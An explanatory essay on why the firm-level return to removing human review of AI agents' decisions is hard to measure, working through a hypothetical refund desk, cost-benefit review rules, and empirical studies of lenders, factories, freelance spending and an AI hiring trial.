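# Why firm-level returns to removing human review are hard to measure

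## What removing human review means and how its return is defined

Human review means that a person checks an automated decision or action before it takes effect and can change or stop it. Firms that use AI systems for routine decisions have to choose how much of this checking to keep. In a typical refund case, a customer complains that a parcel arrived damaged. An AI agent, meaning a system that can take steps in other software as well as produce text, looks up the order and proposes a $60 refund. An employee reads the proposal and clicks "approve". After some months, the firm notices that the employee nearly always approves, and it lets the agent pay refunds on its own.

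The software for this is on general sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud computing arm, describes a call-centre agent that can look up an order, process a refund, and hand the caller to a person at any point. When the company extended its customer-service agents a year later, it again promoted their ability to process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

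Removing human review means letting automated decisions take effect without a person checking them first, even if people still watch totals or audit samples afterwards. The firm-level return is the change in the firm's long-run profit that the removal causes, after all costs the firm bears. It therefore depends on what would have happened to the same decisions, over the same period, had the firm kept review, and nobody observes this counterfactual directly.

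### Kinds of review

A firm can have people review some of an agent's actions rather than all or none. With approval of each action, an employee sees every proposed refund before it is paid. With review of exceptions, the agent pays most refunds itself, and a rule sends a person the exceptions, such as refunds above $200 or a customer's fifth claim in a month. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this second arrangement, which it calls risk-tiered triaging. Automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions, and people handle those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or made with low confidence.

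Sample audits take place after the agent has acted. For example, someone might check 2% of last week's refunds and mark the wrong ones, but it is too late to stop them. A firm that relies on audits alone has therefore removed human review, although it can still estimate its error rate and correct the agent. A firm with no review of any kind sees only totals and complaints.

People may also control an agent in ways that none of these labels cover. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before a task began, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and checked the result. A retailer that stops requiring approval will probably put more effort into setting limits, such as a cap on refund size, and the return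 should include the cost of that effort.

How much a firm loses by removing human review depends on its reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of the system's errors that they find and correct. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate near zero, so a firm that removes that reviewer saves a wage and lets through hardly any additional errors. A return is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the catch rate before review was removed.

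The baseline catch rate may be low. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a stream of approval requests produces "approval fatigue", that people accept wrong suggestions because a machine made them (automation bias), and that people lose the skill of spotting errors when they seldom use it. Their position paper draws on earlier research and is better evidence that the catch rate can fall than of how far it falls. If reviewers do lose skill over time, the return is also harder to measure, because a firm that tests them just before removing them will credit them with catches they would soon have stopped making.

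Skimming can also be a reasonable choice for the reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a cost-benefit decision in which even reviewers who intend to be careful read less closely when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. It also points out that an outsider can't tell from a high volume of AI-written code passing through human review how deep the review went or whether it changed any verdict.

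*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of trust, using sessions of a language model as the reviewer. The true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave that figure, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 reviews; when they gave 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40. Across the whole experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error, and the 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it had not looked at such a line. In the units set by the instructions, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and added 135 minutes of later repair. The experiment was small, and people may react differently, but it suggests that a catch rate is specific to a reviewer in a particular situation and may not apply in another.

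### The gain per decision

With the baseline in place, the gain from removing review is, for each decision:

gain = review labour + cost of delay + cost of correct outputs wrongly overturned − (error rate × catch rate × mean loss per uncaught error)

The first three terms are costs that disappear along with the reviewer. The bracket is the loss that the reviewer had been preventing.

Labour is the easiest term to measure. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) multiply minutes of review by the wage and an overhead factor. Their default values are $45 for a customer-support review, $80 for a coding review and $220 for a financial one. The total can be large. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a figure of 10–15% of working hours for developers who review code at large organisations. Payroll records show total labour costs, but if reviewers also have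 other duties, someone has to work out how much of their pay to count as review.

The cost of delay is harder to measure. A refund that waits for approval may cost the firm an extra call from the customer, or the customer's next order, and no ledger records either. The cost per decision also varies, because other cases wait while a reviewer works on one. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by giving reviewer time a congestion price, equal to the extra waiting that a little more demand for human attention creates. In the model, a draft deserves review only if its chance of being wrong is high enough to justify that price. A firm that stops reviewing half its refunds therefore also speeds up the other half, and a flat charge for delay leaves out that effect.

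Reviewers also make mistakes, such as refusing refunds that the agent rightly proposed. The system logs these refusals as overrides, the same way it logs good corrections, so a firm can separate the two only by having someone judge the overridden cases again.

Ordinary accounts don't properly record any of the three quantities in the bracket. Measuring the error rate requires a sample of decisions with known right answers. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing what reviewers missed, which an override log does not record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes planting known-bad outputs in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. The accounts include part of the mean loss but don't identify it as the result of errors, since a refund paid in error looks like any other refund.

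The catch rate should count only errors that nothing else would have stopped. *The End of Code Review* argues that as AI agents check every file and every change, fewer defects remain that only a human would find, while the cost of human review stays the same. It concludes that for software, this cost already exceeds the benefit. The direction of the argument seems right, but whether a given firm has reached that point also depends on what an escaped defect costs it, which differs enormously between a photo-sharing app and a payment system.

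A firm's accounts show the saving from removing human review much more clearly than the loss. A manager can see payroll fall in the first month but has to estimate nearly all of the loss.

### A refund desk in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a firm makes 1 million refund decisions a year. Review costs $1.50 per decision in labour, $0.30 in delay and $0.10 in correct decisions overturned. The agent is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and an ordinary uncaught error costs the firm $80.

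The agent makes 20,000 errors a year. Reviewers stop 12,000 of them, and the other 8,000 get through with or without review, so they don't affect the comparison. Without review, the 12,000 errors also get through and cost the firm $960,000, or $0.96 per decision. The firm saves $1.90 per decision, so the apparent gain is $0.94 per decision, or $940,000 a year.

| Catch rate | Errors that review had stopped each year | Loss prevented per decision | Gain from removal per decision | Gain per year |
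|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | $0.32 | $1.58 | $1,580,000 |
| 60% | 12,000 | $0.96 | $0.94 | $940,000 |
| 90% | 18,000 | $1.44 | $0.46 | $460,000 |

If a firm doesn't know whether its reviewers catch 20% or 90% of errors, its estimate of the return can vary by a factor of more than three. Removing review still saves money at any catch rate, because even perfect reviewers would prevent only $1.60 of loss per decision and review costs $1.90. Misjudging the mean loss or the error rate is more serious because it can hide a negative return. At a 60% catch rate, removal stops saving money once the mean loss passes $158 or the error rate reaches about 4%.

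The table changes one input and holds the rest constant, which is a little artificial because a reviewer who catches 90% of errors presumably reads more slowly, and so costs more, than one who catches 20%. A reviewer who approves everything overturns nothing, so the $0.10 cost of wrongful overturning also disappears, and the gain from removing that reviewer is $1.80 rather than $1.90. If the firm replaces review with an audit of 2% of refunds at the same labour cost per refund, the gain falls by $0.03 per decision.

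A firm should also be fairly sure of the error rate before it removes review. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that anyone who declares review unnecessary should first have roughly 3/q audits without an error on that kind of task, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. For the refund desk, q is about 4%, so the firm would need about 75 such audits. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time is good enough to go unreviewed by that standard, but it would still fail this test nearly four times in five.

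A real firm would also have to find a comparison that shows what review would have done. It would have to allow for legal costs and reputational damage that arrive late, and for tail losses, which are so rare that most firms see none in a given year and so large that one can outweigh years of savings. It would also have to discount the success stories that firms and vendors choose to publish, and separate its own profit from the wider claim that competition forces firms to give up oversight.

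### When a review is worth its cost

Xu and colleagues state the same trade-off as a rule for the single case. They consider an agent that is about to act and a firm that can either allow the action or intervene, for instance by sending it to a reviewer. Intervention is optimal exactly when

expected loss if allowed − expected loss if reviewed ≥ cost of reviewing − cost of allowing,

where both expectations use whatever the firm knows at that moment. The proof is short. Everything that has already happened is the same under either choice, so only the remaining loss and the cost of the check can differ, and the firm picks the smaller sum. At the refund desk the loss avoided is $0.96 and the extra cost is $1.90, so the average refund should go through unreviewed.

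The rule includes the phrase about what the firm knows because an average can hide a group of cases in which review saves more than it costs. Suppose that 5% of the refunds are for expensive goods, where an uncaught error costs $800, and that an error on the rest costs about $42. The mean is still $80. If the error and catch rates are the same in both groups, reviewing an expensive refund costs $1.90 and prevents $9.60 of loss. Compared with reviewing every refund, dropping review everywhere gains the firm $940,000 a year, while dropping it only for the cheap refunds gains about $1,325,000.

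Xu and colleagues found something similar when they applied their rule to 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents. The rule sent 18.8% of the runs to review or another control, while a panel of AI models recommended review for 51.3%. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases was the same under both. No history of claims against AI agents exists yet, so the researchers assigned the losses by written rules. The result is therefore better evidence of how the policies rank than of how many dollars each would lose.

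The rule assumes that the firm knows the probability of a loss, its size, how far the loss can be traced to the agent, and what a review costs and prevents. Each of these can change whether a review is worth its cost. With the refund desk's error and catch rates, a $1.90 check is worth having when an error costs more than $158. The $45 support review that Xu and colleagues use as their default is worth having only when an error costs more than $3,750, or $2,250 if the review catches every error. They also count only the part of a loss that an insurer would pay. For a typical support customer in their set-up, the deductible is $600, so a mistaken $80 refund would not count as a loss. A firm that uses the rule to judge its own profit has to add these small losses back in.

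A close relative of the rule makes the imperfection of reviewers explicit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) deals with software that reads figures out of financial documents. Review has the lower expected loss, on its model, only if the probability q that the software is right satisfies

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where r is the probability of an error that remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. At the refund desk r is 0.8%, from the 8,000 errors that slip past the reviewers, and c/L is 1.90/80, or about 2.4%. The threshold is then 96.8%. The agent is right 98% of the time, so its output should stand. For the $800 refunds the threshold rises to about 99%, and the same agent needs a reviewer. A single confidence cut-off for all cases would get one of the two groups wrong.

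Both rules treat each error as separate from the others. That is reasonable for refunds, mostly, but an agent's mistake can also become the input to its next action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the cost per action when a share a of actions goes unreviewed as

cost = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa),

with c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the firm should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If β is positive, the last actions to go unreviewed are the most expensive ones, and the best policy can lie in between: when harm is about a third of the review cost, the model's example has the firm review about a fifth of actions.

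At the refund desk, how much the firm should review can depend heavily on β. The model has no catch rate, which in effect assumes that reviewers miss nothing. This makes h $1.60, less than the $1.90 cost of a review. With no spreading (β = 0), the firm should review nothing. With β at 0.5, it should leave only 19% of refunds unreviewed. If customers tell each other which story the agent accepts, a retailer that assumes β is zero for its refunds would be wrong.

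### Automation as a matter of degree

The economics of automation also offers a model in which the firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and the amount of human work follows from that choice. The total cost of a task is

cost = labour cost without AI × (1 − δ·r(a)) + κ(a, Y).

Here δ is the share of the work that an AI system could technically take over, r(a) is the fraction of that share that a system with accuracy a saves, and κ(a, Y) is the cost of building such a system and running it for Y decisions. Higher accuracy saves more labour, but each further improvement costs more than the last because it takes more data, more computing or a larger model.

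A firm automates a task fully if each gain in accuracy, up to the level the task requires, saves more in labour than it costs. If the added cost exceeds the added saving before that level, the firm stops at a lower accuracy and people do the rest. If even a modest system costs more than it saves, people do everything. Partial automation can therefore be the cheapest option permanently, rather than a stage on the way to full automation. A vendor that sells one refund agent to a hundred retailers spreads the fixed cost of accuracy across them, so full automation becomes worthwhile in some cases where no single retailer would have built it.

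At the refund desk, the agent and its reviewers together get about 99.2% of cases right, setting aside the reviewers' own mistakes. If the task requires that accuracy, the firm can remove the reviewers once an agent reaches 99.2% alone. Improving the agent from 98% to 99.2% is worth buying if it costs less than the $1.9 million a year the firm spends on review.

The model takes as known the wage, the time a person needs per decision, the number of decisions, the required accuracy and the AI's whole cost curve. It also assumes that people close whatever gap the AI leaves, so the finished work always meets the standard. It therefore can't account for a catch rate of 60% or a loss from uncaught errors. The model is useful for finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed quality, but not for deciding whether to accept lower quality in return for lower cost. A firm faces that decision when it considers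 removing review from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, and to make it, the firm needs the rule in Xu and colleagues and a realistic estimate of the loss.

### Private and social return

All of these sums include only costs and benefits to the firm, so the firm-level return is a private return. A social return would also include costs and benefits to everyone else. The retailer loses the money when the agent pays a refund that wasn't owed, but the customer loses it when the agent refuses a refund that was due. In that second case, the retailer suffers only if the customer complains successfully or shops elsewhere.

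The firm's return and the combined return to the firm and its customers can differ in sign. Suppose that each uncaught error at the refund desk costs customers a further $80 that the firm never reimburses. Removing review lets 12,000 more errors through, so customers lose $960,000 a year. The firm still gains $940,000, but the firm and its customers together are $20,000 worse off.

Contracts strongly affect who pays for an AI agent's errors. Xu and colleagues observe that providers of AI agents often disclaim liability for consequential damages, leaving users with uncompensated losses. They also observe that organisations keep human sign-off partly so that someone remains accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. If a retailer rewrites its terms so that customers bear more of the loss, its private return on removing review rises, even though the errors do as much damage as before.

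Some of the outside effects favour removal. Customers get their money sooner, and the $0.30 for delay covers only what waiting costs the firm. If faster refunds were worth another $0.50 per decision to customers, the $20,000 loss would become a gain of $480,000. The saving in wages needs a correction in the other direction, because the firm keeps all of it but society gains only to the extent that the former reviewers find other useful work.

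## Comparing a firm with its own past or with other firms

A firm that wants to know what it gained by removing human review usually compares its costs and losses before and after the change. Outside researchers more often compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Both comparisons need a substitute for the counterfactual, because company records contain only what happened. Last year's refunds are a fair substitute only if this year's would have been the same had the firm kept human review, and there are usually good reasons to doubt that.

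### What goes wrong in a before-and-after comparison

Firms tend to remove review first where the AI system is already reliable, which is sensible but makes removal look better than it is. Suppose half of the refund desk's million cases are lost parcels, which the agent can check against tracking data, and it gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other half are damage claims, and it gets 3.5% of those wrong, so the average is still 2%. The firm stops reviewing the lost parcels. Wrong refunds then go out in 0.5% of lost-parcel cases and 1.4% of damage claims, where reviewers still catch 60% of the errors. Refunds seem to go better without a reviewer when a manager compares the two groups. Removing review gains the firm $1.66 per lost parcel but would gain only $0.22 per damage claim.

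The same bias affects comparisons between firms. A retailer with a good agent will probably drop review sooner than one with a bad agent, and it will then have lower losses partly because its agent was already better.

Removal also tends to coincide with other changes. Suppose instead that the refund desk drops all review in the same month that it installs a new model, which halves the error rate to 1%. Before the change, 8,000 errors a year got past the reviewers. Afterwards, 10,000 get through. The firm subtracts the $160,000 cost of the 2,000 extra errors from the $1.9 million it saved on review, and concludes that it gained $1.74 million from removing review. But with the new model and the old reviewers, only 4,000 errors would have got through. Removing review let through another 6,000, so the gain from removal was $1.42 million, and the other $320,000 came from the new model. Layoffs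 or a reorganisation in the same quarter can also bias the estimate in either direction.

When reviewers leave, the firm also loses its main record of errors. The refund desk's reviewers logged 12,000 good corrections a year. Without them, the firm learns of an error mainly when a customer complains, and customers who receive money they weren't owed don't complain. If 14,000 of the agent's 20,000 errors are overpayments, and a third of the customers in the other 6,000 cases complain, the firm records 2,000 errors. Recorded errors have then fallen from 12,000 to 2,000, while the errors that take effect have risen from 8,000 to 20,000. An audit of 2% of refunds would find about 400 errors if the auditors missed none. Without an audit, the firm can reconstruct the record later only if it kept the photographs and messages behind each decision.

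Even a firm with perfect records often sees only the outcome of the choice someone made. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. If a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the AI system would have accepted, the lender never finds out whether the officer prevented a default or turned away a good customer. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017 and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because every additional repayment record also comes from a loan that somebody granted. Choosing at random which cases go unreviewed would help, but ordinary company records don't include such random choices.

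### A lender that brought people back

One lender in Zhejiang province, China, removed human decision-makers and later restored them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) obtained its loan records for *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Its typical customer is a small business owner who wants to borrow several hundred thousand yuan. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers made the decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application alone. Since then, the system has recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and an officer has made the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about 30 minutes.

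The company brought people back because the AI system was rejecting too many applicants, not because too many borrowers were defaulting. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. It rejected so many applications that the company's growth suffered. Part of the loss from removing review was therefore business the company never did, which would not have appeared in any error log.

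This history would make a poor before-and-after comparison because the interest cap arrived at about the same time as the officers, and the officers were new hires rather than the people who had made the decisions before 2021. Chen and colleagues therefore stayed within a single year. For each of 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024, they estimated what the company would have earned by following the AI's recommendation.

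The actual profit on a loan is the borrower's payments plus anything the company recovered after a default, discounted at the interbank interest rate, minus the sum lent. For the AI's version, the researchers scaled the sum borrowed and the repayments of principal in proportion to the credit limit that the AI had recommended, and then applied the AI's interest rate. The officer's contribution is

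100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount actually lent.

In the researchers' worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer granted 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much under it, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

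Across all loans, the mean contribution was −0.495% and the median was 0.02%. Officers added to profit on 52% of loans. The middle half of the results ran from −2.9% to +3.2%, but a long tail of bad decisions pulled the mean below zero. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% at each end, the worst result was −27% and the best was +11%.

### How far the lender's figures can be trusted

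The AI had advised refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. An AI working alone would have made none of these loans, so its profit depends on what the company would have done with the money instead. In the 2025 version, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent to the same borrower at the AI's suggested rate. In a later version, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), they assumed that the company would have earned the average rate on the previous month's loans.

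| Average over the same 18,490 loans | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit per loan, 2025 method (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |
| Profit per loan, 2026 method (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

With that one change, the officers' mean contribution went from −0.495% to +0.209%. The newer assumption seems better, since it makes little sense to credit the AI with interest from a borrower it would have turned away. But it assumes the company could have lent the money to someone else immediately, whereas the company had brought officers back because it was refusing too many people to grow. If the money would have gone unlent, the AI's profit on the loans it would have refused was roughly zero. The officers' contribution would then be much larger, provided those loans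 made money on average.

The result also depends on the assumption about how much people borrow. The borrower in the worked example wanted 100,000 yuan, which the AI's limit would have covered. If the borrower had drawn that amount at the AI's higher rate and repaid on the same schedule, the company would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would have been −1.05% instead of +2.44%.

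Both versions also assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, reasonably finds this the most troubling assumption. The officers lent more money, for longer. If the larger loan caused a borrower to default, the officer caused the loss, yet the researchers count the AI's smaller loan as a failure too. Similarly, when the AI advised refusing someone who then defaulted, they don't count the loss it would have avoided. The error could also run in the other direction, because some borrowers who repaid at 14.5% might have defaulted at 18% or gone to another lender.

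Another problem is that the sample omits applications that officers refused, including those the AI would have approved. In those cases the officer blocked either a bad loan or a good one, so the study can't supply a catch rate. Liu suggests that the company count them, and says that the gap matters little if they are below 5%, but that at 20–30% the findings about when officers help would need much stronger caveats. The sample also excludes 6,730 of the 28,137 loans approved in 2024, because they had not matured when the researchers collected the data. These probably include many of the longest loans, which officers favoured more than the AI did.

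Neither version deducts the officers' salaries and bonuses, which are the main saving from removing them. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024. At the average profit per loan, that officer earned the company about 830,000 yuan a year under the 2026 method and lost it about 180,000 under the 2025 method. So even loan-level data that few outsiders see don't show whether the return to removing review at this lender is positive or negative.

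The study is more informative about when officers did well. Chen and colleagues found that officers' contribution was about 0.9 percentage points higher on loans where the officer had noted that the borrower's family would help. It was about 1.1 points lower when officer and borrower came from the same province, and 0.7 points lower when the officer was behind colleagues in approvals. The company had encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress in real time on a large screen.

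In July 2024, the company began to judge officers equally on default rates and on the number of loans approved. The penalty for a shared home province then shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4. But results got worse for borrowers who also had loans elsewhere, perhaps because the officers now had more to consider. Together, the factors explain only about 3% of the variation between loans, and the missing refusals could distort some of their estimated effects. Still, the return to removing these officers seems to have depended on how the company paid them, and to have changed within the year.

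### Comparisons across firms

Studying many firms at once makes the results less dependent on the peculiarities of one lender, but the large datasets contain no information about review. They record whether a firm uses AI, what it spends or how many people it employs. A company that has a person check every AI output looks the same in the data as one that checks nothing. If AI users do badly, it might be because they pay for both the system and the reviewers, or because they removed the reviewers too soon.

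The evidence for American factories comes from a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The survey asked about specific technologies, such as machine vision, and about AI in six functions, including quality control and sales forecasting. It predates the spread of generative AI.

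*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links plants' survey answers to their output and costs. Before any adjustment, plants that used more AI produced more value. That advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for size and industry. After they also adjusted for management practices and capital, a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use was 1.33% less productive.

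A second method gave a loss of about 44%. It compares plants according to whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, and assumes that this expertise affects how well a factory runs only through AI use. Nobody can test that assumption directly. McElheran and colleagues apply the figure only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, and treating it as typical would be a mistake.

Among firms that survived, early adopters tended to grow faster after their initial losses. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. A firm that judged AI adoption after one year could therefore mistake a temporary adjustment loss for a permanent one. A firm that removes human review is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary gain as permanent, because the savings come first.

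This study comes closest to addressing human oversight in its results for older plants. About half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, which include regularly reviewing performance indicators and looking for the root causes of problems. But these practices concern how people run a factory, and a plant could keep all of them without anyone checking an AI system's decisions.

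*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) covers 13,331 listed firms from 2010 to 2025. It uses a language model to find statements in earnings calls that a firm was actually deploying AI, and counts the firm as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such statements. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, so the study pairs 1,296 of them with similar firms that had not adopted.

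Pairing adopters with similar firms makes a large difference to the estimated effect on employment. In an earlier version from March 2026, Rice and Guerrini found almost no effect when they compared all adopters with all other firms. With matched firms, adopters' employment growth was 1.1 percentage points a year lower. The revenue estimates are less stable across versions. In March, they found no difference in revenue growth between adopters and their matches. In June, after tightening the definition of adoption and changing the matching, they found that adopters' revenue growth was 1 to 2 points lower.

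The June version also splits the results at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, adopters' employment has grown 0.7 points a year more slowly than that of their matches, and their revenue per employee has grown 1.6 points faster, although the revenue result is only marginally significant. The researchers acknowledge that matching can't account for a company that was already planning a restructuring and mentioned AI at the same time.

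The panel's closest measure of a firm-level return is the profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. One method estimates an average change of −2.3 percentage points and another +0.6, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.0 respectively. For a retailer with $1 billion in sales, the refund desk's gain of $940,000 would add less than 0.1 points to the margin. The panel would have almost no chance of detecting a real return of that size, even if earnings calls disclosed which firms had stopped reviewing their AI's decisions.

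Spending data measure costs more precisely. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payments by thousands of firms that use Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens works. The study covers firms that bought work on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT appeared, and follows them to the third quarter of 2025. Firms that had relied most on freelancers cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to firms that had relied on them least. Among the most reliant firms, each dollar less spent on freelancers was associated with only $0.03 more spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the next most reliant group, the figure was $0.30.

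These numbers probably overstate the saving. The most exposed firms spent at least 75% of their money on freelancers in one quarter of 2022, and a share that high would tend to fall even if AI had never improved. Stevens notes that their freelance spending had been significantly higher in late 2021, before the AI tools arrived. If some of the fall would have happened anyway, AI replaced less freelance work than the numbers suggest, and each dollar of work it replaced required more than three cents of AI. The payments also leave out the salaries of engineers who build and maintain the new systems and of employees who check the AI's output. A firm that moved from paying freelancers to paying salaried reviewers would therefore seem to have saved nearly all of its former freelance spending. The data also don't measure the quality of the work.

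Surveys can ask managers about returns, but managers have no counterfactual either. US finance chiefs surveyed in *AI Survey Appendix* reported an average labour productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. In another survey, described in Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026), nearly 6,000 executives had seen little impact over the previous three years but expected improvement in the next three. About 95% of the sentences about productivity in US earnings calls that mention AI refer to future gains, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

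Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, looked more directly at whether replacing people pays. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. These reductions were about equally common among companies that reported higher returns from the technology and those that reported modest or negative returns. Gartner concludes that layoffs free up budget but don't create returns.

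That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The returns are the executives' own assessments, and companies in trouble may be quicker to cut staff, which would hide a benefit from cutting. The sample is also small enough that a gap of eight percentage points in the rate of cuts could be chance, even if the 350 companies were split evenly between the two groups. And job cuts are a poor measure of how much review a company has removed. A company can lay off its marketing department and keep every reviewer, and a retailer can stop reviewing refunds without cutting jobs by moving the reviewers to the phones.

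## What experiments have randomised so far

A firm can create the missing comparison by randomly choosing which cases a person reviews. At the refund desk, software could pick half of a month's refunds at random to go out unreviewed and send the rest to reviewers as before. With about 40,000 refunds in each half, the two groups would contain nearly the same mix of lost parcels, damage claims and dishonest customers, and a new model or a reorganisation during the month would affect both. The difference in average cost between the groups would then estimate the effect of removing review.

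Random assignment also avoids the selective labels problem. If a lender randomly assigns applications to two ways of deciding, it can compare the average profit per application in each group, counting each refusal as zero.

A trial measures only the difference between its groups. What it can show about human review depends on what the researchers randomised, which outcome they recorded and for how long, and whether people still checked the AI's output.

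### Replacing the interviewer

One large hiring trial tested AI interviewers but kept human reviewers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups: 40,103 to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, 13,557 to be interviewed by a human recruiter, and 13,396 to choose between the two. In every group, a recruiter then reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

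| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Relative to human interviews, AI interviews raised offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The retention gain came from more people starting, because in both groups about 82% of those who started were still there a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, gives a 6% retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started work. In the paper, that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

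A month is a short time in this industry, where turnover is as high as 60% a year by American estimates. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive, so the extra offers are less likely to have gone to worse applicants.

Recruiters made the hiring decision in every group, so the trial tests replacing the interviewer, not removing review. If anything, the AI's interviews had more independent checking, because the people who judged them had taken no part in them, whereas recruiters who conducted interviews judged their own. Recruiters gave slightly higher scores to the AI's interviews but seem to have relied on those scores less and put more weight on the language test. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from how recruiters used the AI's interviews, and a firm that also let the AI make the offers could lose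 that part.

The trial does contain some evidence about delays from human review. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median time from interview to offer decision was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. The AI reached applicants sooner, in about a third of a day instead of half a day, but the whole process took a median of 22 days rather than 19. Automating the interviews moved the queue to the people reviewing them. These waiting times can't be converted into a labour cost, because a recruiter may spend only five minutes on a file that waits six days.

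Jabarian and Henkel's cost estimates also include no separate charge for the time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they didn't conduct. They put a human interview at $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview at between $1.30 and $3.03, plus a one-off $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, the firm saves $1.18 per interview and recovers the set-up cost after 8,475 interviews. At the highest, it never recovers that cost. Even the $1.18 saving would pay for little of the recruiters' review time. The estimates are adjusted figures, not the company's accounts. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

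### Software against human underwriters

A trial in car lending included a group with no human review. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or its human underwriters. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

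The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. The software's loans also had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

This is strong evidence that software can replace underwriters profitably, but it doesn't measure the return to removing review, which is the difference between software alone and software whose decisions people check. The lender had no group with such checks. Software alone earned about 29.1%. If checks by underwriters would have raised that to 31%, dropping them would have cost the lender money unless the saving in wages was larger than the lost earnings. If checks would have lowered earnings to 28%, dropping them would have made the lender money even before counting wages. The trial's results are compatible with either.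 The Zhejiang lender that Chen and colleagues studied had people reviewing an AI's advice, but no random assignment.

There is some reason to think these underwriters would have made poor reviewers. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the software's advantage came mainly from risky and complex ones. This finding counts against the usual advice to automate the easy cases and keep people for the hard ones.

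The underwriters' incentives seem to explain part of the result. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and its underwriters were competing with other lenders for the dealers' business. They approved a disproportionate number of risky borrowers just below the limit, at lower interest rates than the software would have charged. The same problem might have continued if the lender had kept the underwriters as reviewers.

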